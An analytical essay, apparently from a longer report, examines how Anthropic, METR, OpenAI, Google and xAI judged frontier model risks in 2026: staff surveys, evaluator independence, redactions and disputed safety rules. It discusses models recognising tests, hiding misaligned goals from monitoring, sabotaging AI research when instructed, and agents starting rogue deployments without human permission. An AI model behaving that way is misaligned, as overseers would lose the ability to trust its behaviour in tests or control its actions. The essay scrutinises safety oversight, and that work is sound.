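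The follow-up made no difference by the standard that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5. The first answers would already have met it, because five of 16 is less than half and the median productivity estimate was again a doubling. This mostly shows how weak the old standard was, since it would have supported a rule-out even if seven of the 16 had been convinced that the model could do the job.

The written comments were more informative than the count. Staff thought the model lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans when given new information, and lost track of context in large codebases. But some had seen it finish a junior researcher's week of work in under a day with some guidance. Separately, Anthropic looked at how its staff used the model and found a significant number of real tasks it had failed that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

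Those failures are better evidence than the survey of 16 people, because a model that keeps failing ordinary parts of a job cannot fully automate that job. They are weaker evidence of what the same model could do with three more months of work on its tools. Anthropic also described the failures only in general terms, though it later sent METR some examples of the model's mistakes.

### What sixteen answers of "below 50%" can show

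The survey is useful evidence that the model had not plainly crossed the threshold. If Opus 4.6 had been able to replace junior researchers across the company, more of the people using it there would probably have noticed.

The survey does little to distinguish a small chance from a moderate one. If all 16 respondents privately put the chance of a drop-in replacement at 40%, each would tick "unlikely", and Anthropic would report that nobody thinks the model meets the threshold. Anthropic would report the same thing if all 16 put the chance at 1%.

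Agreement among 16 people does not lower the chance either. They are all estimating the same event from overlapping experience of the same model, so their estimates can't be multiplied as if they were independent witnesses, which would give $0.4^{16}$, or less than one in two million. If 16 forecasters with the same weather data each put the chance of rain at 40%, the best estimate is still about 40%.

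The sample was also too small to show precisely what the rest of the staff thought. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 people at random and all had answered "unlikely", up to 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level, because $0.83^{16}\approx 0.05$. Five of the 16 disagreed in their first answers, which for a random sample would give a 95% range of 11% to 59%.

Anthropic then used the survey to support a claim about catastrophe. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability and $c$ the probability of a catastrophe if it does. The risk by this route is

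$$R = p\,c.$$

If all we know from the survey is that $p$ is below one half, we can conclude only that $R$ is below $c/2$, which is half the risk for a model known to have the ability. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means at most one in a thousand. The survey would then support that rating only if $c$ were at most one in 500. Anthropic gave no estimate of $c$, wrote that the probabilities were "difficult to assess", and attributed its "very low" rating to the model's limited capabilities, that is, to $p$.

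Anthropic can reasonably reply that its risk report is about models that could automate nearly everything people do to advance a field, which is much harder than replacing one junior employee. There could be a 40% chance that a model can do the easier task and a far smaller chance that it can do the harder one. But the survey did not measure the gap between the two, and Anthropic had written in the system card that even the margin to the lower threshold was "unclear".

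The survey's 50% cutoff also reversed the burden of proof in Anthropic's policy. An employee who saw a 30% chance that the model had crossed the threshold had given the company a reason not to rule that out, but the survey counted that employee as in favour of ruling it out.

### METR's criticisms of the survey

METR rated each of its criticisms minor, significant or critical, and rated none critical. It rated the lack of lower options significant, because from this question alone the chance could be anywhere between 0% and 50%. It suggested adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

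METR also had a more basic doubt, which it rated significant too, about whether employees can answer such questions accurately at all. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It especially distrusted guesses about how much more a model might do with better tools when respondents had barely used that model. Finer answer options would not fix this, because someone who writes "1%" can be as mistaken as someone who ticks "unlikely".

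METR thought the survey's title and opening line could make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out ASL-4, but it treated this as a minor issue and did not object to Anthropic telling staff what the survey was for. Anthropic had also placed the central question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The framing may have mattered more than METR suggested, since respondents read the expected answer before giving their own.

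Two other minor criticisms were that 16 responses was a small sample and that Anthropic's risk report omitted the word "modest" from its description of the question. The omission slightly overstated the result, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough might still think that large ones would be.

METR graded the follow-up with the five respondents as another minor issue. It thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, and pointed out that Anthropic had contacted only those whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to expect that these conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only summaries of them.

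The follow-up could have biased the count even without any pressure. Suppose one in five respondents misread the question, whichever way they answered. About two of the eleven who chose "unlikely" would then have misread it, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold. When a company checks only the alarming answers, its corrections can only make the result more reassuring. Anthropic had a good reason to query people whose own answers were contradictory. But it contacted all five respondents when only several had contradicted themselves, and it reported no similar check on the eleven.

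METR's two remaining criticisms, both significant, concern the argument Anthropic based on the survey. Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons development, and METR wanted an explicit argument for this. Anthropic also considered only full automation. METR replied that progress could still speed up massively if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction. A survey about replacing junior researchers would not have covered that possibility, however well it was done.

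### Making the verdict matter less

Anthropic called its judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It expected assessments like the survey to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future", and thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross the threshold.

Anthropic had prepared for this when it released Opus 4.5. It said then that its promised sabotage risk reports, which cover misaligned goals, would let it comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

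Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argued that the model was very unlikely to be consistently pursuing dangerous goals, because its training gave it little incentive to develop them, testing and monitoring had found no evidence of them, and it probably could not have hidden them from those checks. The report also argued that the model's limits in reasoning and long-term planning would make it very hard for it to do serious harm under the company's monitoring. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

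Anthropic sensibly responded to a doubtful verdict by acting as though the model might have crossed the threshold, but the report did not fully replace the verdict. Part of its argument depends on the model being limited at long tasks, which Anthropic was also trying to establish with the survey. The report also leaves out harm driven mainly by people's own intentions. The February risk report covers one such danger, that a government could use automated research to gain a decisive advantage over other countries. There, Anthropic still relied on the judgement that the model could not do the research.

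### Saying in advance what would count as dangerous

Anthropic never specified what result would have made it declare that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. A high score on the automated tests called for closer scrutiny, which consisted of a survey with no fixed cutoff. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, reviewed evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded in June 2025 that the companies seldom explained what result would change their minds.

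OpenAI's biology tests of o3 were only one of his examples. Google DeepMind had judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in biology and related fields, and published its results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or that it would be safe even if it were stronger. OpenAI had argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them, but OpenAI did not say what score would be sufficient. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly without explaining what they meant or which tests its verdict depended on.

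Stein-Perlman found some verdicts credible. Google DeepMind's hacking results were low enough to suggest that its models were safe, even though the company had named no threshold. But scores can change a great deal depending on how a company calculates them. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score as about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. Without knowing what score would have been alarming, readers cannot tell whether that correction should have changed the verdict.

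He also noticed that Anthropic had gone back to using a biology test after writing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had saturated it and that it was no longer valid for a rule-out. When Anthropic reported on the Claude 4 models, it wrote only that they were below the threshold on that test and did not mention its earlier warning.

One commenter on his review defended very high bars, arguing that current tests do not require long memory or learning on the job, and that this explains much of the gap between a model's scores and its usefulness at work. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 4.6. If the argument is right, high scores do not prove that a model is dangerous, and a company needs some other kind of result that could.

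A company can change a danger level after setting it. Anthropic ran a trial in which PhD-level biologists used a model to help work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and it counted the critical errors in their plans. It had earlier said that an average below 4.5 errors out of 18 would be an important sign of growing capability. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory. The biologists averaged 6.6 errors, so the model passed under either threshold. But if a later model's users averaged three errors, that result would no longer count as a warning sign, as it would have under the original threshold.

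Anthropic's research threshold now includes a "double the pace" test, which comes closer than anything in the February survey to stating in advance what would count as a failing result. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on the trajectory of its models' capabilities, the kind of evidence that could show such an acceleration. But to apply the threshold, staff must estimate how fast AI would be advancing without AI's help, which they cannot observe. Anthropic's August finding that the pace had not doubled depended partly on that estimate.

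## METR's reviews of Anthropic and the terms on which they were made

METR's criticisms of the staff survey come from one of several reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments that it published in 2026. That year it also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and wrote a joint report on four companies. Readers can use these documents to check whether an evaluator goes easy on a company whose permission it needs, because METR described the terms it worked under and sometimes admitted that they had affected it.

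### Who supports METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) gets most of its money from donations. Its listed supporters include foundations, individual donors, pooled charitable funds and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It also takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it avoids the usual conflict of interest of an auditor paid by its client.

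METR receives model access and free usage credits from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It calls the credits significant and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Access is probably the bigger source of dependence. A donor could replace the credits, but only Anthropic can show METR an unreleased Claude model or the private version of an Anthropic risk report, and it can refuse next time.

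### A scale that protects correct conclusions

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR picked out five main claims. For each one it rated the reasoning and, where relevant, the presentation of the evidence, and stated separately whether it agreed with the claim. Its ratings had three steps:

- **Sufficient:** METR found no issues, or only minor ones unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion.
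- **Significant issue:** at least one problem creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the key conclusion.
- **Critical issue:** at least one problem is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
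| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports must cover more | Sufficient | Yes |

Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR agreed that the model could not do this and that the risk was very low, but it was "uncertain" that the first claim supported the second, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

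If METR already believes a conclusion for independent reasons, no flaw in the company's argument can make it disagree, so no flaw can meet the definition of "critical." A company could therefore avoid the worst rating by submitting a single sentence with no evidence, provided METR knew the sentence was true.

In May, METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers were inadequate. So Anthropic may have avoided a "critical" rating partly because of evidence that its own report did not contain. METR said plainly in its summary that the report failed to support its conclusion, but the ratings alone do not show this.

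### Reassurance from after the release

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 in March. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. If Opus 4.6 recognised Anthropic's tests, its good behaviour in them would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

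METR added that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. By May it could cite months of use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. METR had also run its own tests of the model.

This is good evidence about the model. Suppose that before release there was a 10% chance that a model had a dangerous ability, and that if it did, there was an 80% chance that someone would publicly demonstrate it within three months. After three quiet months, the chance falls to

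$$\frac{0.10\times 0.20}{0.10\times 0.20+0.90}\approx 2\%.$$

But the people who decided to release the model had to work with the 10%. A later reviewer can confirm that they were right without showing that they had good reason to be confident. If the model had been dangerous, the same months of public use might have caused the catastrophe instead of providing the evidence. Public use would also reveal little about a danger that arose only inside the company, where staff use models that the public never sees.

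METR began its formal review of the automated research section on March 6, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so its findings could not have affected the decision to release the model.

### Two versions of one review

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27 it sent two finished versions. In the original, METR judged the risk report as it then stood. In the updated version, it judged the report as it expected Anthropic to revise it.

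METR left one significant issue and one minor one out of its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the staff survey. METR had originally found a significant issue with the presentation of the evidence. In the update it reported no issues of that kind, although Anthropic had not yet published the corrections. Both versions had the same central finding, that the evidence was inadequate but the conclusion was correct.

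METR published both versions and recommended the original, as it had with its March review. This seems a good way to handle corrections, because a company gets credit for fixing a mistake and readers can still see the finding that it made one.

The corrections were small. More broadly, METR advised looking for earlier signs of acceleration than a staff survey could give, such as Anthropic's research spending and the efficiency of its algorithms over time.

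### What Anthropic concluded in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to July 15. The company based its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they were very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all situations without detection, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the forms of misalignment it considered more likely. It listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which had been METR's main worry in March.

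Anthropic raised its rating of this risk to "low", even though it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating of "very low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with "noticeably less conviction", in the words of ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the 186-page document for security specialists. (In February, Anthropic had called the risk "low for the time being" in one place and the chance of a catastrophe "very low" in another.) Benzinga reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and internal systems.

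Anthropic's public finding that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research kept its models below the research threshold. METR read a private version of the same report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

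The public statement agreed with Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the line. If an estimate is just below two and as likely to be too low as too high, there is nearly a 50% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic's doubts about its estimate would lower that chance, but it still considered a crossing plausible. This is a mild case of an inflated verdict, because "not yet" may have been true but Anthropic was less sure of it in private than in public.

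Anthropic benefited from changing the burden of proof. Its 2025 rule would have treated a model that had plausibly crossed the threshold as having crossed it. Under the July 2026 wording, the same estimate left its models below the threshold, so neither the remaining promises to delay nor the automatic requirement for outside review could apply.

### The October and November reviews

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether the argument was coherent but had few ways to discover what Anthropic had left out. They called their review "relatively lightweight", and had taken it on before Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's.

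METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic had shared extensive internal data along with the private report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about the model but faulted the evidence for them. In November, it still agreed about the level of risk but doubted that the models were below the threshold, which is the part of the policy that carries consequences. This was the closest METR came in these reviews to a failing verdict on a model. By then, almost four months had passed since the July cut-off, and METR had already tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

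On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was moving in October. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building better AI systems.) Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the study in one sentence, which put the pace at around double that of a year earlier and left out most of this uncertainty.

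A day later, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Her colleagues had said "plausible" about models from July, while she was writing about Anthropic's pace up to October, so her stronger wording doesn't show that they had softened their verdict. That same week, Anthropic had stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in a filing that US companies make before selling shares to the public.

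Cotra also explains why doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger speedup in researchers' labour. Progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, so she estimates that algorithmic progress would have to speed up two- to threefold for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four- to ninefold. She then raises the figure to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff had informally reported about twelvefold. If these rough estimates are right, a company could be far into automating its research before it reaches a threshold set at double the overall pace.

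### Who could block or cut what

The terms varied as much as the verdicts did.

| Publication in 2026 | Could a company veto it? | What could a company redact? | What did companies redact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research review, May | Yes | Sensitive information | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | No | Its own non-public information | Some supporting details, not all of them marked |
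| Misalignment review, October | Yes | Any part | Nothing |
| Research acceleration study, November | No veto among the stated terms | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In May, Anthropic could check METR's review before publication because the two were working under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Anthropic also held a general veto, which METR said was because they were still piloting the process. METR hoped to limit future checks to redactions, but Anthropic still held the veto in October. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback led to only minor changes, none of which altered their conclusions.

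For both November publications, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its opening note that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

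A lack of redactions is a poor sign of independence, because the publications that Anthropic could veto had none, and the one with the most redactions had no stated veto. The November team had far more that Anthropic would want to keep secret than the October reviewers, who had seen one document, because it had seen internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is believable because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help its rivals do the same, but outsiders can't check whether this reason explains every redaction. METR also disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. Readers would have most wanted to see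 this evidence for themselves, because careful people could disagree about it.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the study at all, and he credited Anthropic for allowing it. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company and read the redacted material.

### A report that nobody could veto

METR's Frontier Risk Report came from the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and shared information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company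 and agreed with that company which non-public facts METR could disclose, then wrote the public report.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected this limitation to weaken substantially within months. The companies had no right to approve the report. They received a draft as notice one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

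This conclusion was more alarming than those METR reached in its March or May reviews of Anthropic, but it was about the industry as a whole. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so no company had to answer for the conclusion alone. A harsh verdict is easier both to publish and to ignore when it covers four companies at once.

METR was candid about the compromises it made. It wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, which influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It let companies withdraw without public disclosure, and it set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not always indicate where. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant"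 to its main assessment.

A reader commenting on the report took this to mean that METR had held back criticism to protect its relationships, and wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The comment goes slightly too far, since a careful editor would cut a claim that was hard to defend and beside the point. But METR mentioned those omissions in the same paragraph as its dependence on the companies, and it is hard to believe that it would have been as cautious with a flattering claim.

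### Producing facts and analysing evidence

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes between evaluators who produce facts and evaluators who analyse the evidence a company gives them. METR does both, often in the same document. It produces facts when it runs a model on METR's own tasks and estimates how long a task the model can handle, and it analyses evidence when it judges whether the argument in a risk report holds.

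Evaluators need a company's cooperation much more to analyse its unpublished documents than to test a model that anyone can use. METR tested DeepSeek's and Qwen's models without the developers' involvement, and neither developer could have stopped it from publishing the results. Other researchers can also repeat a test or compare its result with their own, but they cannot repeat a judgement about documents they have never seen.

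In May, METR's criticism of Anthropic came from analysis, while its agreement that the risk was very low rested heavily on facts from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. METR said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had only been able to analyse the report, so the independent facts made its verdict more favourable to Anthropic.

In November, the important information was inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument became hard to sustain once METR included unreleased models. An evaluator who refused all private access would have avoided Anthropic's redactions, but could easily have missed the acceleration.

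Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for much auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on such tests. She wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Six weeks after she published this, her employer had to issue a major finding without most of its best evidence.

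### Whether dependence softened the verdicts

METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in March, May and November. This could reflect leniency, but an honest reviewer would also have agreed if the risk was low each time. Their disagreements on other points are more useful for judging METR, because METR had to choose whether to make them public.

In May, METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, in a review that Anthropic could have blocked. Anthropic gained nothing from that finding except a reputation for tolerating criticism. This counts against the idea that evaluators who depend on a company for access have to approve whatever they see. It doesn't show how METR would have handled a finding that the risk was high.

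The November finding is a less clear test. It contradicted both the impression Anthropic had given in August and the expectations of METR's own people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But news that a company is improving its models twice as fast as before is partly good for a company preparing to sell shares. The finding also supported Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards had failed would have been harder for METR to publish and for Anthropic to accept.

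METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report is the best evidence of softening, because METR had little to gain from admitting that relationships had affected its decisions. It admits to restraint over details, redactions and comparisons between companies, but stands by its conclusions. The published evidence indicates that METR's dependence on access has left readers with less information about individual companies, but does not show that it changed METR's view of how high the risk was.

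METR's assurances about its conclusions don't rule out influence by Anthropic, because they cover only what happened after METR submitted a draft. An evaluator who knows that the company can block publication may choose milder words before anyone asks. Readers also see only the reviews that are published. If a company blocked two harsh reviews out of ten, the public would see eight mild ones, each with a truthful statement that the company had not changed the evaluator's conclusions. No such case is publicly known at Anthropic, but a nondisclosure agreement could keep one hidden.

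The terms of the May review offered some protection against this, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way while it lasted. If METR had announced the review and then published nothing, outsiders would at least have known to ask why. By contrast, the companies in the Frontier Risk Report pilot could leave without outsiders knowing they had taken part. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that under the closer arrangement announced in October, Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

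## Disputed rules at OpenAI, Google and xAI

Anthropic rewrote its rules before they could force it to pause, whereas OpenAI, Google and xAI each left a rule in place and released a model that seemed to break it. The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, has accused all three of breaking their rules, and Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026). Most of the accusations match the companies' own documents, but Gallagher mislabels one important number and omits a second apparent breach at xAI.

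### OpenAI and the autonomy condition

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model can reach that level by automating either whole attacks or the work of finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities.

OpenAI used three tests and would consider a model High only if it passed the threshold on all of them. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. In one test, a model must attack a simulated network from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had solved eight. OpenAI was still not certain that the model had High capability, but applied the label because it could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded in a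 post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

Outsiders can misuse a model that is good at hacking, and the model itself might escape the company's control or sabotage its research while staff are using the model. OpenAI prepared extensively for misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and requiring frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. The dispute is about safeguards against escape or sabotage by the model itself.

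Gallagher argues that the High rating should have triggered those safeguards too. OpenAI said at the start of its system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", but much later in the document it conceded that readers of its Preparedness Framework might expect more than it had done. It had recently realised that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when this capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of steps without help.

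Whether OpenAI had complied depended on how the rule was read. If it applied to every High cyber model, OpenAI had not met it. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of these models for five months, but it reviewed their activity only afterward. It admitted that this would not be adequate for a formal report on its safeguards for internal deployment.

OpenAI's own description of the text favours its critics. It acknowledged that a reader could take the rule to cover any High cyber model, and it promised to make the autonomy condition more explicit. It put "in conjunction with" in quotation marks but did not cite a passage that applied those words to this rule. According to Gallagher, both Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the language was not ambiguous. The condition is sensible policy, since a model that can hack but cannot carry out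 a long plan is much less likely to escape, but that does not show that the rule already included it.

The condition alone would not have excused OpenAI. The company also had neither a robust test nor a threshold for long-range autonomy, and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. It wrote that it did not yet have evidence that the model had the necessary autonomy. OpenAI therefore resolved uncertainty about cyber capability against the model but uncertainty about autonomy in the model's favour.

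| If tests neither establish nor rule out autonomy | Doubt counts against the model | Doubt counts in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability is enough to trigger the rule | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| The rule also needs long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | **No safeguards required** |

OpenAI needed both the narrower reading and the generous treatment of doubt to reach the result it did.

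The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and its *Model Evaluation* supports OpenAI. The model completed none of the long attack scenarios, and it consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent across several stages or to adapt when its early assumptions proved wrong. Irregular found it broadly similar to the previous models.

But OpenAI had reported in the system card that its own network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testing centre found that the model could keep making progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better than expert practitioners at sabotaging AI development when instructed to do so. Apollo's tasks were short and did not require the model to evade realistic monitoring, so they are weak evidence about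 autonomy. Still, Apollo warned that results like these could reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied partly on such inability, though OpenAI also cited monitoring that suggested the model had little tendency towards misalignment.

OpenAI may have noticed the ambiguity so late because this was the first release for which the cyber rule mattered, and people often notice that a rule is unclear when they first have to apply it. OpenAI also disclosed the problem voluntarily. But a company that discovers an ambiguity just before a release has a strong interest in how it is resolved, and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to choose the other reading.

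OpenAI promised clearer wording in future versions of the framework. That could settle the question for later models, but it would not change what the February text required for GPT-5.3-Codex. In August OpenAI tightened its practice for Astra, which it later rated Critical. SecurityWeek reported that the company now required isolated test environments, strict network restrictions and better protection for the model's weights. These controls address the risks of internal use, which were at issue in February. But OpenAI introduced them for a model approaching a higher threshold, so they are not evidence of what it thinks a model at the High level needs.

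### Google and the model behind Deep Think

Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers four main dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) presents the company's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. The framework, as quoted by Gallagher, requires Google to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

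On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. In its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model must work out the rule behind unfamiliar visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The foundation that runs the test verified the new score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) states that the questions came from a semi-private set, which makes memorised answers a less likely explanation.

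Google published no safety results with the update. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, asked whether he had missed the system card and said it seemed "nuts" if Google had not produced one after such a jump. He added that the incentives are bad if companies draw criticism for disclosing risks but not for publishing nothing.

A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026) that Google corrected its initial statement, saying that the greater capability did not technically trigger the framework, but that Google had done extra testing anyway and would soon share the results.

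The quoted rule supports the critics, because an increase in performance triggers it and a rise from 31.1% to 84.6% would be hard to call immaterial.

Google has two reasonable replies. First, ARC-AGI-2 measures skill at puzzles, and a model can improve at those without getting better at virology or hacking. Second, the 31.1% is the score for Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode, not for the previous version of Deep Think. Some of the gain probably came from the extra reasoning Deep Think does on every problem rather than from the update, and Google already offered a Deep Think mode before then.

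Neither reply removes the need for a new evaluation. Someone has to test the updated system to learn whether its gains extend to dangerous tasks. A system can also become more dangerous even if the underlying model stays the same, as GPT-4 Turbo did when researchers gave it better supporting software. Google could rely on its November tests only if they had covered a version of Deep Think about as capable as the updated one, or had left a wide enough margin for the improvement.

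Gallagher suspects that the update also moved Deep Think to a new underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released with its own model card a week later. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the model the "next iteration" in the series, which fits Gallagher's suspicion but would fit just as well if Google had developed the two products side by side. The timing is suggestive but does not prove the claim.

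Google may also have done what its rule required. The passage Gallagher quotes is about carrying out evaluations, and Google says it carried some out. If it finished them before February 12 and they covered the framework's main dangers, the company did not break a promise to test the model and failed only to show that it had. On launch day, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model at all.

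### xAI and the limit on lying

xAI, which makes the Grok models, had the clearest rule of the three. A draft from February 2025 applied only to future models "not currently in development", and xAI (2025) promised an update within three months. The update took six. In the finished *Risk Management Framework* of August 20, xAI (2025) made its criterion for deploying a system "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK."

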